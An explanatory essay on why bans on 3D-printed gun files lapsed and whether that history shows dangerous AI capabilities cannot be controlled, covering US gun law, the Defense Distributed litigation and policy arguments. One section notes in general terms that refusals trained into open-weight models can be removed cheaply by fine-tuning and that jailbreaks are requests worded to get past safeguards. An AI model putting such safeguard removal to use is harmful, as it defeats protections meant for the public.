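# Bans on 3D-printed guns and restrictions on dual-use AI: why some bans lapse and what makes a technology controllable

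## What printable guns and dual-use AI are

A 3D-printed gun is a firearm with at least one main part made by a 3D printer, a machine that builds solid objects from a digital design. Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can help with harmful work as well as legitimate work. The two technologies have little in common, but some writers on AI policy compare them because of the Liberator, a plastic pistol whose design files kept circulating after the US State Department ordered them off the internet in 2013. These writers argue that if the government could not stop the spread of one pistol's design, it will not stop the spread of a dangerous AI model either. The strength of the comparison depends on what a printer makes, what a shop sells, what an AI company publishes and what US law counts as a gun.

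### From a design file to a gun

Every printed part begins as a three-dimensional drawing in computer-aided design software. A second program, called a slicer, divides the drawing into thin layers and turns them into instructions for the printer. The usual desktop printer then melts plastic and lays it down line by line, as van der Heide and Mensley explain in *3D Printed Guns*, a guide on the trade site All3DP. Huang writes in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that printing takes anywhere from a few hours to a few days, and that complex designs often need a good deal of finishing afterwards.

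This process is the same whatever the object is for, so one printer and slicer can make a bracket, a toy or a pistol frame. They are general-purpose tools, meaning machines or programs that have many lawful uses but can also serve a harmful one. A gun file, by contrast, is a digital design that can only be used to make a firearm or firearm part, either on a 3D printer or on a computer-controlled mill that carves metal.

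Printable guns vary in how much of the gun is printed. The Liberator was all plastic except for a nail and a small block of metal, which kept the design within the federal law against undetectable guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, tested copies in 2013 and found that they fired one or a few shots before destroying themselves, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Monitoring* (2021).

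Later makers mostly stopped printing the parts that take the force of the shot. In a hybrid gun, the maker prints the frame or receiver, the body that holds everything together, and buys a metal barrel, slide and springs. Van der Heide and Mensley describe hybrids as much more reliable and capable than all-plastic guns. The pistol that police linked to the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 was a hybrid with a printed frame and a metal slide and barrel.

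So the printer supplies the body and a shop supplies the metal. This matters because US law treats the body as a firearm in its own right. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires those in the gun business to hold a federal licence, keep sales records, run background checks on private buyers and, if they make or import guns, mark them with serial numbers. These rules apply to "firearms", which the Act defines to include any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, any weapon that someone could readily convert to do so, and the bare frame or receiver. *Firearms* (Cohen and Long, 2025), a primer from the research service of the US Congress, describes the frame or receiver, which every gun has, as the primary structural component, housing the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism. Where the receiver comes in two halves, as on the AR-15 rifle, ATF counts the lower half as the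 firearm.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a Supreme Court case about gun kits, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote only that Congress "presumably" chose to regulate the frame or receiver because of its special role in building a gun. The choice also makes practical sense. People take guns apart and replace worn pieces, so a tracing system needs one lasting part to carry the serial number. If no single part counted as the gun, a dealer could also sell the whole thing in pieces and never run a background check.

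Federal law doesn't regulate most other parts, including barrels and magazines, so a buyer can order them without a background check. A cheap printer can make the one part that would trigger the legal requirements. This weakness hardly mattered in 1968, because the equipment and designs for making a decent gun at home cost far too much for most individuals.

### Ghost guns, kits and prints

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* defines a privately made firearm as one that someone other than a licensed manufacturer has completed or assembled, and that has no manufacturer's serial number. Under federal law, a person who may own a gun may generally make one for personal use without a licence or serial number. Making one is a crime if the law bars the maker from having guns (as it does convicted felons), if metal detectors cannot pick up the gun, or if the maker lacks the prior approval required for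 certain classes of firearm, such as silencers. Some states have stricter rules.

These weapons are popularly called "ghost guns", a confusing name because many people associate it with 3D printers. According to ATF (2022), the name spread as police recovered more and more guns built from commercial parts and kits, which the agency could not trace. The typical kit contains an "80 percent" frame or receiver, a factory-made piece that still needs some final drilling or milling. The buyer finishes it at home and adds the remaining parts, which are often included in the kit. One kit that the Supreme Court considered contained all the parts for a semi-automatic pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. Sellers argued that an unfinished receiver was not yet a firearm and sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal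 government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

Few of those seem to have been 3D-printed. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General looked into this in 2021, ATF could confirm 12 cases of printed guns over four years, while police had recovered 8,712 suspected privately made firearms in 2020 alone. The figure of 12 is probably an undercount, perhaps a large one, because ATF's tracing system gave police no way to record that a gun was printed. It is also old, but van der Heide and Mensley still attribute most ghost-gun seizures to kits in a June 2026 version of their guide, though they note that campaign groups report a rise in printed ones.

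The distinction matters because kits have sellers, whom a rule can regulate. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats kits and unfinished receivers as firearms if a buyer can readily complete them, so the legal requirements for firearms apply to them. The Supreme Court held in 2025, by seven votes to two, that the 1968 Act allows such a rule. In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas nonetheless found key parts of it unconstitutional, partly because it fails to fix the point at which a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. His order protects only Defense Distributed, the company behind the Liberator, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). That same week an appeals court threw out a suit in which California and the gun-control group Giffords challenged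 the rule as too lax. The Trump administration had defended the rule in court, as Stempel (2026) reported in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

The AI systems at issue are large models of the kind behind chatbots. Such a model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs it on vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but copying the finished weights takes very little because they are an ordinary computer file.

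Who controls the model depends on whether the company keeps that file or publishes it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send it requests and receive answers over the internet but never hold the weights, so the provider can change the model, refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, prefer this term to "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. They also stress that a release cannot be undone. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the licence may not prevent them. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers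 allegedly used them anyway.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the weights, as when a developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, or checks on suspicious accounts. Filters and account checks work only while the provider runs the model, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to install them. Trained refusals stay in the downloaded file, but Özcan and colleagues report that users can remove them with little cost or effort by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Hosted models are also vulnerable to "jailbreaks", requests worded to get past the safeguards, but the provider can respond to a jailbreak once it learns of one.

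The term "dual-use" comes from trade law. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service report, applies it to goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military applications. In discussions of AI, the distinction is usually between legitimate and harmful work, and a dual-use capability is one that helps with both. The standard example from cybersecurity is finding flaws in software, which helps maintainers repair a program and attackers break into it. In biology, a model that can reason about what makes a virus more infectious could help a team design vaccines, but it could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

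People disagree about how much AI models help with misuse, and whom they help. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described a broad consensus that future models would very likely give significant help to motivated users with average expertise, in areas from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. They said nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety.

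An AI model is therefore only partly comparable to either the printer or the gun file. It has a wide range of uses, like the printer, but once its weights are out, people can copy it easily, as they can the gun file.

### Export control and the posting of files

The State Department, which has no authority over ordinary gun sales inside the country, issued the 2013 order against the Liberator files. It did so under export control law, which requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some defence articles, according to Kerr and Casey's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The State Department's list, the US Munitions List, covers weapons and the "technical data" needed to make them, so export controls could apply to the drawing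 of a pistol. In 2020 the government moved many firearms to the Commerce Department's separate list, but a court order kept gun files under the State Department until May 2021.

Posting a file online can count as an export because a public web page is open to every country, including embargoed ones. The Commerce Department's rules exempt most software and technology that anyone may obtain without restriction, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes files posted online in a form ready for a machine to produce a firearm, frame or receiver. Guidance from Commerce's export office, BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), extends this exclusion to design files that software can convert with little or no further work. Posting such a file requires a licence, BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial, and a violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The guidance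 leaves making and owning printed guns inside the United States to domestic law. The regulation has a comparable clause for some encryption software but none for the weights of AI models.

### Four places where a rule can bite

Printing a gun takes a file, a printer and some metal parts. Lawmakers can regulate any of these, or the harmful use of the finished gun. They can regulate AI at the same four points (information, tools, physical inputs and harmful acts), though the boundaries between them are less clear.

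The export rule on gun files restricts information. Its nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, a tiered system in which a developer may release a more capable model openly only after showing that it is safe enough. The comparison is imperfect because a gun file is useless until someone prints from it, whereas weights are both the information and the tool, and need only a suitable computer to run.

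Rules about the tool regulate the machine rather than the file. New York enacted such a law for guns in May 2026. Printers sold in the state will have to detect firearm designs and block them from being printed. For AI, a government could require the provider of a hosted model to build in safeguards against requests for help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks.

ATF's kit rule regulates physical inputs by requiring serial numbers and background checks for gun kits. AI's physical inputs are less obvious, but training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and a government can restrict who buys them.

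The remaining option is to regulate the act itself. Most of ATF's powers are of this kind. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the agency has no authority to regulate 3D printers or design files, but enforces the laws on illegal sale, possession and use however the gun was made. Breaking into a computer is likewise a crime whether or not an AI model found the way in. These laws put no burden on hobbyists or researchers, but they require the police to find the person responsible. The federal government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace the owners of guns without serial numbers had been "almost entirely futile".

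## How the controversy over printable guns faded and returned

The State Department tried to stop printable guns by restricting information, starting with one publisher. At the beginning of May 2013, Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, test-fired the Liberator and put its files on the website of his group, Defense Distributed, where anyone in the world could download them. Within days the department told the group to take them down. The legal dispute over gun files went on for another eight years, and public interest in it rose and fell for reasons only partly related to the guns.

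### The letter of May 2013

The department wrote to Wilson on 8 May, and Gizmodo Australia published the full text. The letter is more tentative than its reputation. The department said that Defense Distributed "may have released" controlled technical data without permission, and it listed ten files, including the Liberator, a silencer adapter, a rifle sight and an anti-tank warhead. It asked the group to submit each one for a formal decision on whether the US Munitions List covered it. Until then, the group was to treat all ten as controlled and immediately remove them from public access. The department later decided that only some of the files were controlled, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019).

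The department was using export law, so its concern was foreigners getting the files. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, noted that US citizens could legally make these guns and would still be able to regardless of how the case came out. *Ghost Guns* (2019), a history of the dispute in an American Library Association journal, adds that the group remained free to distribute its files within the country by other means. The so-called ban was an instruction to one publisher to stop offering files to the whole world.

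Wilson took the files down on 9 May. He told Forbes that the group had to comply, but that removing them from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. By the next day, users had put the files on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, as Macpherson (2013) reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*. Mega, a storage service in New Zealand, deleted its copy within a week, and its chief executive said it would help identify the people who had downloaded the file if a court required it, according to NBR's *Mega deletes 3D printer gun file* (2013). But one willing host was enough to keep the files available. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit noted that all of them were still on sites like The Pirate Bay, and Fortune (2018) wrote that they had never been out of circulation.

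The best-known figure from that week, 100,000 downloads in two days, came from a member of Defense Distributed speaking to Forbes, according to Reason's *Blueprint for 3D-Printed Gun Draws at Least 100,000 Downloads in Two Days*. The group had a motive to publicise a large number because it wanted to show that nobody could suppress the files. Mega's chief executive also mentioned an estimate of 100,000, though he may have been repeating the same figure. Even if the figure is right, a count of downloads doesn't show how many people printed or fired a Liberator.

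The letter did have a lasting effect on its recipient, Defense Distributed. According to the Fifth Circuit, the group had posted no new files by September 2016 and was still asking for permission to do so. The files it held back included instructions for the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine it sold for making metal rifle receivers. Other designers shared files without waiting for permission. Around the beginning of 2017, The Outline's *The 3D printed gun scare never actualized* reported that a group called FOSSCAD kept a collection of pistol and rifle designs on GitHub, a mainstream site for sharing software.

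### The lawsuit and the settlement

In May 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued the State Department, arguing that the requirement to get approval before publishing violated their rights to free speech, to bear arms and to due process. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have let the group post its files during the case. The trial court refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in September 2016. It weighed the possible harms without ruling on the free-speech question, and accepted that keeping weapons data from foreign enemies fell squarely within the government's interest in national security. That reasoning applied mainly to the new files, since anyone abroad could already get the old ones. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2018 (Snopes, 2018).

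The government had won at every stage so far, and in early April 2018 it asked the trial court to dismiss the suit. That same month it reached a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed nearly everything it wanted. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020). The State Department agreed to write a rule taking certain gun files off the Munitions List, to allow their distribution immediately while it worked on the rule, and to send Defense Distributed a letter approving them for unlimited release. It also agreed to pay $40,000 of the plaintiffs' legal fees. The department proposed the rule on 24 May and took public comments until 9 July. The settlement became public on 10 July, so most commenters could not have known about it.

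*Ghost Guns* calls the reversal inexplicable, but the State Department did give a reason for the wider rule, which covered most ordinary firearms as well as the files. According to the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the department said that these weapons gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage, and that many were widely available in shops at home and abroad. That is a sensible reason to stop treating a hunting rifle as a munition, but it doesn't address the department's earlier warnings about files that let people make a gun without going to a shop.

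### The states go to court in Seattle

Defense Distributed expected to start posting again on 1 August 2018. On 30 July eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and the next day the federal court there issued an emergency order blocking the release. The states argued that the State Department had failed to give Congress the required 30 days' notice, and that the policy change interfered with their power to protect public safety. The court replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction on 27 August. In November 2019 Judge Robert Lasnik ruled that the policy change was unlawful, finding it arbitrary and procedurally improper (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *Court agrees with AG Ferguson*).

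Lasnik's ruling concerned how the State Department had changed its policy, so the department could try again with a better procedure. On 23 January 2020, the State and Commerce Departments published final rules that moved most ordinary firearms, along with their files, from State's control list to Commerce's. Commerce had at first planned no special treatment for gun files. Since its rules generally exempt anything already published, a person could have freed a file from control by posting it. Many people objected, and by the estimates that the Ninth Circuit cites, their objections made up between an eighth and a third of all comments on the State Department's proposal. Commerce then added a paragraph to keep posted gun files under control.

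The states didn't think this was enough, and on the day the rules came out, 22 of them and the District of Columbia sued again. Their brief, quoted in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, argued that the move "would effectively deregulate" gun files. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that its rule "does not deregulate the transferred items". On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Richard Jones in Seattle let Commerce take over regulation of the guns but kept the files under the State Department.

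The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 27 April 2021 by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's decision, so it did not decide whether Commerce's control was adequate. Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the new system would escape proper oversight. Commerce took over regulation of the files when the ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, according to its Federal Register notice, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

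### The federal restriction that remains

Some federal restriction on posting gun files has been in force almost without a break since 2013, even though the government gave up its case against Defense Distributed. The only gap was from 27 July 2018, when the State Department carried out the settlement, to 31 July, when the Seattle court blocked it.

The surviving restriction is the licence requirement for posting machine-ready gun files, which Commerce added in 2020 as section 734.7(c) of its export regulations. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), none of the usual licence exceptions apply, and files posted before May 2021 need a licence just as new ones do. But the rule covers less than the State Department's earlier controls. It applies only to machine-ready files for complete firearms,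 frames and receivers, whereas the department's 2013 letter defined technical data to include drawings, photographs and written instructions, and its list of ten files included a sight and a muzzle brake.

The paragraph was still in the regulations on 13 August 2026, according to eCFR. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security cancelled nearly all the limits on firearms exports that it had added the year before, but its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) did not change this paragraph. Defense Distributed has meanwhile gone back to court, accusing the federal government of failing to honour the 2018 settlement, according to *Appendix Volume 2 of 2* (2026), a Supreme Court filing.

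The restriction probably doesn't stop much. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, complains in *Printing Violence* (2025) that people continue to post gun files freely and that some sites host them without reservations. Other sites make members declare that they live in the United States, which at least follows the logic of export law, but these sites also offer files that have been downloaded thousands of times.

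### Three explanations for the quiet years

In May 2013 Senator Charles Schumer of New York called the Liberator "stomach-churning", and Representative Steve Israel wanted to outlaw homemade plastic guns that could get past metal detectors. The Department of Homeland Security warned police that limiting access to such guns "may be impossible". But in December Congress renewed the existing law against undetectable guns for ten years without adding anything about printing. Philadelphia banned unlicensed gun printing, but few others followed at the time. Nearly four years after the Liberator appeared, The Outline looked for violent crimes involving a printed gun and found none.

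One explanation is that the early guns were bad. Matt Stultz, who covered digital fabrication for the magazine *Make:*, told The Outline that the guns worked and were dangerous, but that shooters often had to pry out the spent cartridge with pliers after each shot. He said he could make a better gun from hardware-store parts. Even Wilson moved on from plastic pistols to a machine that mills metal receivers. The timing is also roughly what one would expect if poor quality had held people back. A 2023 study by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, which Everytown summarises, counted gun files on the open web by year of publication. The numbers fell in 2017 and 2018, rose quickly from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022, with a clear shift from all-plastic guns to more reliable designs that use some metal parts. Police began finding many more printed guns at about the same time.

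Another explanation is that Americans had easier ways to get a gun. In 2013 the country had about 300 million guns for 315 million people, according to Macpherson, while a popular desktop printer cost $2,199. Someone who could pass a background check could buy a far better weapon in a shop, and someone who couldn't might buy one on the street. Stultz thought that any way of making guns at home would have to become extraordinarily cheap to compete with street sales. Police in California recovered 26 ghost guns at crime scenes in 2015 and more than 12,000 in 2021, according to *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good*, a March 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Most of America's ghost guns in those years came from kits, so while the controversy over printing faded, people were making untraceable guns at home in large numbers with a factory-made receiver and a drill.

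These two explanations reinforce each other, because a bad weapon is even less attractive when a good one is easy to get. Evidence from the United States alone can't separate the two explanations.

The third explanation concerns public attention. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is initially confident that something can be done. Later people realise how much money a solution would take, or how much they would have to change their own lives, and they become discouraged, bored or distracted by a newer issue. After that the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, even though it may be no better than before.

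The years from 2013 to 2017 are a poor test of this idea, because there was hardly any crime for the public to lose interest in. The first stage of alarm does not fit very well either, since officials doubted from the start that they could do much. The events of 2018 are better evidence. On 31 July, the day before the files were due to return, the court in Seattle issued its emergency order, a senator introduced an unsuccessful bill to ban online gun files, and President Trump tweeted that selling plastic guns to the public "doesn't seem to make much sense!" The only new development was the legal deadline, since the guns had not changed and the files had been available all along.

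The following years fit the same pattern. Gun files multiplied after 2019 and police found more printed guns, yet Everytown says that many Americans first heard of such weapons when Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024. Political attention seems to have risen and fallen with court dates and famous crimes more than with the number of guns, though a proper test would need polls or counts of news stories for each year. The first two explanations account well for the lack of early crime. Downs's cycle helps explain why politicians were more excited in 2013 and 2018, when there was little visible harm, than in 2021, when there was more.

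### Where guns are hard to buy

If easy substitutes kept Americans from printing guns, printing should matter more in countries where ordinary people can't easily buy a gun. There is some support for this, since the most serious early case was in Germany. In 2019, five years before the Thompson killing, a neo-Nazi named Stephan Balliet tried to storm a synagogue in Halle, failed to get in, and shot four people elsewhere, killing two. At least one of his guns had printed parts. Just before the attack he wrote that his methods might interest people in "no fun countries", meaning countries with strict gun laws.

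Everytown cites several more European cases from terrorism researchers such as Rajan Basra, Rueben Dass and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. Spanish police broke up a workshop that held 19 printed handgun frames, explosive precursors and white supremacist material. Finnish police arrested four members of a neo-Nazi cell that wanted to start a race war, and seized four printed guns. In 2025 a British court convicted three men of planning an attack on an Islamic centre, and police found that one of them had a printed gun. In Australia, officials in Perth seized 21 printed guns from one home in 2024.

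European enthusiasts also changed the designs. An American with a printed frame can order the barrel and slide by post, but in much of Europe those parts are regulated too. Jacob Duygu, a German designer who used the pseudonym JStark1809, therefore helped create the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that needs no commercial gun parts. It became one of the most popular printable designs in the world. Duygu presented the gun as a defence against tyranny, but Basra traced anonymous posts to him that were full of racism and threats against women.

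All this fits the idea that people print guns when they can't easily buy them, but a campaign group selected these individual cases to make a point, and most ended with an arrest before anyone fired. In the British case the men also had crossbows, hunting knives and a tomahawk. In the best available count, published in 2024, Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 186 police encounters with printed guns around the world between mid-2014 and August 2023, and 110 of them were in North America. If strict laws were the main reason to print a gun, one might have expected most of them to be elsewhere.

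Distinguishing the number of printed guns from their share of gun crime probably resolves some of this. North America has more hobbyists, printers and gun parts for sale, and most US states allow people to print guns for themselves, so police there unsurprisingly find more of them. But those 110 cases over nine years are few compared with the more than 19,000 ghost guns that American police sent for tracing in 2021. In countries where armed crime is rare, a few dozen cases make up a larger share of it. The comparison suggests that easy substitutes keep printed guns a small part of American gun crime without making them rare in absolute terms.

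### Better guns and a killing in New York

By the early 2020s the weapons had improved greatly. Online groups of designers test one another's work, report faults and publish new versions, much as programmers do with open-source software. The 2023 study found more than 1,000 gun designs in some 2,100 places online, including Google Drive and GitHub. Printers had also become cheaper and easier to use. A reliable beginner's model now costs about $250, and the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, according to trade association figures in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

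Writers on both sides of the gun debate agree that printed guns are now good. Everytown describes some as comparable to factory-made weapons. A Reason writer, who is delighted by the improvement, assembled a printed pistol with bought metal parts in a little over half an hour, and then a rifle, with an expert looking on. Both worked, though the pistol's magazine slipped out at the range.

Reason and Everytown also agree that the market for kits has shrunk. Reason reports that major online sellers shut down after the Supreme Court upheld ATF's kit rule, and Everytown says that people who want to evade the law are now turning to printers. Both have a motive to tell this story, since Everytown wants new rules for printers and Reason wants to show that gun control is futile, but their agreement makes it more believable. If they are right, kits had been an easier substitute for printing, and limiting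 them made printing more attractive.

Wilson had said for years that a prominent shooting with a printed gun would bring a crackdown. After Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, was shot and killed on a Manhattan street, Wilson told Reason, "That was Mangione. And it didn't happen", referring to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of the killing. The crackdown came later. In March 2025 the Manhattan district attorney asked Creality, a large Chinese maker of printers, to remove gun files from its online platform and to have its machines detect and stop gun prints. In May 2026, a year and a half after the shooting, New York passed its law on print blocking, and California was considering a similar one. The new rules targeted printers rather than files.

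### How many guns are printed

News stories about these laws often cite a sharp rise in homemade guns. In 2017 police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made firearms that they had found while investigating crimes, and by 2023 the yearly number was close to 27,500, according to a Justice Department report described by ABC News. The count doesn't show how many of the guns were 3D-printed, and most of the increase had already happened by 2021, when gun kits were still easy to buy.

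The count also does not measure crime directly. It includes a gun only if police find it, recognise it as privately made and submit it for tracing. In 2017 many officers had little experience with guns that lacked serial numbers, so some of the growth must come from better training and reporting. The figures therefore don't show that criminals used seventeen times as many homemade guns in 2023 as in 2017. The rise is too large to come only from better training and reporting, but nobody knows how much of it does.

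Few counts cover printed guns alone, and each is flawed. In 2021, ATF could show auditors only its 12 confirmed cases. In a January 2025 report, which Everytown quotes, the agency said that police had "increasingly encountered" printed guns, but that phrase includes no count.

Schaufelbühl and colleagues' count of 186 encounters is more useful. They published it in a forensic science journal and had no obvious stake in the result. They also found that incidents rose thirteenfold between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, but the starting number was small. With 186 cases in the whole study, the earlier three years can't have had more than about 13. The researchers relied on news stories and police reports, so they will have missed any gun that nobody publicised, and some of the rise may reflect growing interest among journalists. The true number of encounters is almost certainly higher than 186, and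 the rate of growth could be higher or lower than they found.

The largest figure comes from David Carpenter, whose company, Aves Rails, sells small metal parts for completing homemade pistols. He told Reason that orders had grown from three or four a day to thousands a month, and that every set ends up in a printed gun. He has an interest in making his market sound big, and he can't know what each customer does with the parts. But if he is even roughly right, Americans print far more guns than police ever see, and most of those guns belong to hobbyists who never commit a crime with them. Police counts would then be a poor guide to how many people can make a gun, though they may still help show how many misuse one.

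### What officials feared and what happened

While it was fighting Defense Distributed in court, the government argued that people could use unrestricted gun files to make guns that were "virtually undetectable" by metal detectors. It also said that foreigners might use the files to carry out assassinations, attack aviation, or supply terrorists, guerrillas and countries under embargo. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington repeated these concerns in its 2020 order, after the government had dropped the argument.

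Some of these predictions came true years later. Terrorists in Europe did acquire printed guns. In Myanmar, rebels fighting the army after the 2021 coup used the FGC-9, mostly early on, to train recruits and to ambush soldiers for their better weapons. The Thompson killing was an assassination by most definitions. But the Liberator had little to do with any of this. Duygu developed the FGC-9 in Germany, where an order to a company in Texas had no force, and the pistol in the Thompson case had a metal barrel and slide that a metal detector would have found. The undetectable plastic gun that caused so much of the alarm in 2013 is almost absent from the later cases, because designers who wanted a reliable weapon went back to metal.

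Much of the harm in the United States has been more ordinary than the government predicted. By 2024, six years after the order to Defense Distributed ended, its files had stayed online throughout and police were finding printed guns on people who could not legally buy one. Everytown lists a Maryland man with 15 convictions, a Texan under a domestic violence protective order, and a 14-year-old who ran a gun-making business from his home in Detroit. It also describes a growing trade in printed conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. In 2020 Steven Carrillo, an extremist who had bought one, killed a federal security officer in California with a converted rifle. Police recovered 784 per cent more conversion devices in 2023 than in 2019, though many of these are metal ones from China. The State Department's warnings about the files had focused on foreign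 enemies because export law gave it power over foreign access but not domestic access.

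## The argument from printed guns to AI

The idea that printable guns would show the limits of regulation is older than the Liberator. Cody Wilson set up Defense Distributed the year before the gun's release, with the declared aim of using technology to make gun regulation pointless, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal. Only a few writers have since explicitly applied this idea to AI. Several others reach the same conclusion about AI without mentioning guns.

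### Who makes the comparison

Guillermo Power's 2026 essay, *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, compares proposals for gun-blocking software in 3D printers with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Power adds British demands for access to encrypted messages and Indian rules on labelling AI-generated content, and thinks all four must fail because the technologies are nearly impossible to control. Power argues that a printer can't tell a gun barrel from any other tube, and that its owner can change the software anyway. The order, Power says, took the models away from law-abiding security teams while the dangerous ability appeared elsewhere. Sixteen days after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported a model that came close to Mythos at finding software flaws. Power wants independent technologists to rate proposed rules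 for feasibility, complexity and side effects before politicians vote on them.

Open Source Defense's *OSD 384* (2026), an issue of a gun-rights newsletter, applies gun politics to AI but doesn't mention printed guns. Its argument is mainly about rights. It prefers the Second Amendment to the usual free-speech defense of free technology, and takes the amendment to mean that dangerous technology should be in many hands. It urges Anthropic and OpenAI to sue the government instead of cooperating. A reader's comment is closer to Power's view. The reader thinks that campaigners won the 1990s fight over encryption mostly because nobody could stop encryption, and that AI models that run on people's own computers have the same advantage. The reader adds that the big AI companies lack this advantage because their need for money and physical resources makes them vulnerable to pressure.

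The comparison can also support restriction. In *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Lee (2025) argues that governments can track, license and confiscate guns, whereas nobody can retract a released model. Lee therefore wants developers to settle who is responsible for a model before they give people access to it. This argument relies on ordinary guns and would fit an unregistered printed pistol badly.

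Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, discusses printed guns and AI in the same book, *Power to the People* (2020), but her main precedents are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. In her reply to reviewers in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), she says the book covers the sharing of gun files over encrypted platforms and has a chapter on autonomous systems and AI. She accepts that such technologies spread easily but still wants a "middle way" between authoritarian repression and what she sees as American indifference. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, argues that this is harder than it sounds, because the low cost, ease of use and portability that attract terrorists to a technology also make it useful to everyone else.

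The gun comparison seems to have played little part in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that open-source software had been good for the world and that broad liability waivers had helped it succeed. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* called the bill an attack on open source. In the same year, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reported on the risks and benefits of open weights for "dual-use foundation models", a phrase that takes "dual-use" from export control.

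Open-source software is a more favorable precedent for open AI models than 3D-printed guns are, but that comparison is imperfect too. Programmers with a program's source code can change any part of it and rebuild the whole program. People who downloaded Meta's Llama 3.2 could adjust its weights, as Lawfare points out, but they couldn't retrain it from scratch because Meta had not published the training data.

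### The argument in four premises

Nobody appears to have set out the whole argument step by step. Put together from its various supporters, and in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. The US ban on publishing gun files lapsed because the government could not enforce it.
2. The government could not enforce it because the files copy freely and run on general-purpose tools.
3. Dangerous AI capabilities share those features.
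4. A ban that determined people evade is not worth its cost.

Therefore, restrictions on the misuse of AI will fail or do net harm.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes. The order to Defense Distributed ended in a settlement, but the argument holds only if the settlement happened because enforcement was hopeless.

Premise 2 is strongest if it requires both free copying and general-purpose tools. Free copying alone wouldn't defeat a ban, since a leaked blueprint for a jet engine is of little use to someone without a factory. General-purpose tools wouldn't be enough either if only a few people had the design. Gun files were hard to suppress because anyone could get the design and many people could buy a machine to print it.

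Jeremy Howard (2023) makes the fullest case for premise 3 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, though he doesn't mention guns. He compares an AI model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can build one that can't be used for harm. He adds that weights are just numbers, which people can copy and share for free. He thought that limits on computing power would also fail, because owners of gaming computers could train a model together over the internet, and he called the whole attempt at control "pointless and ineffective".

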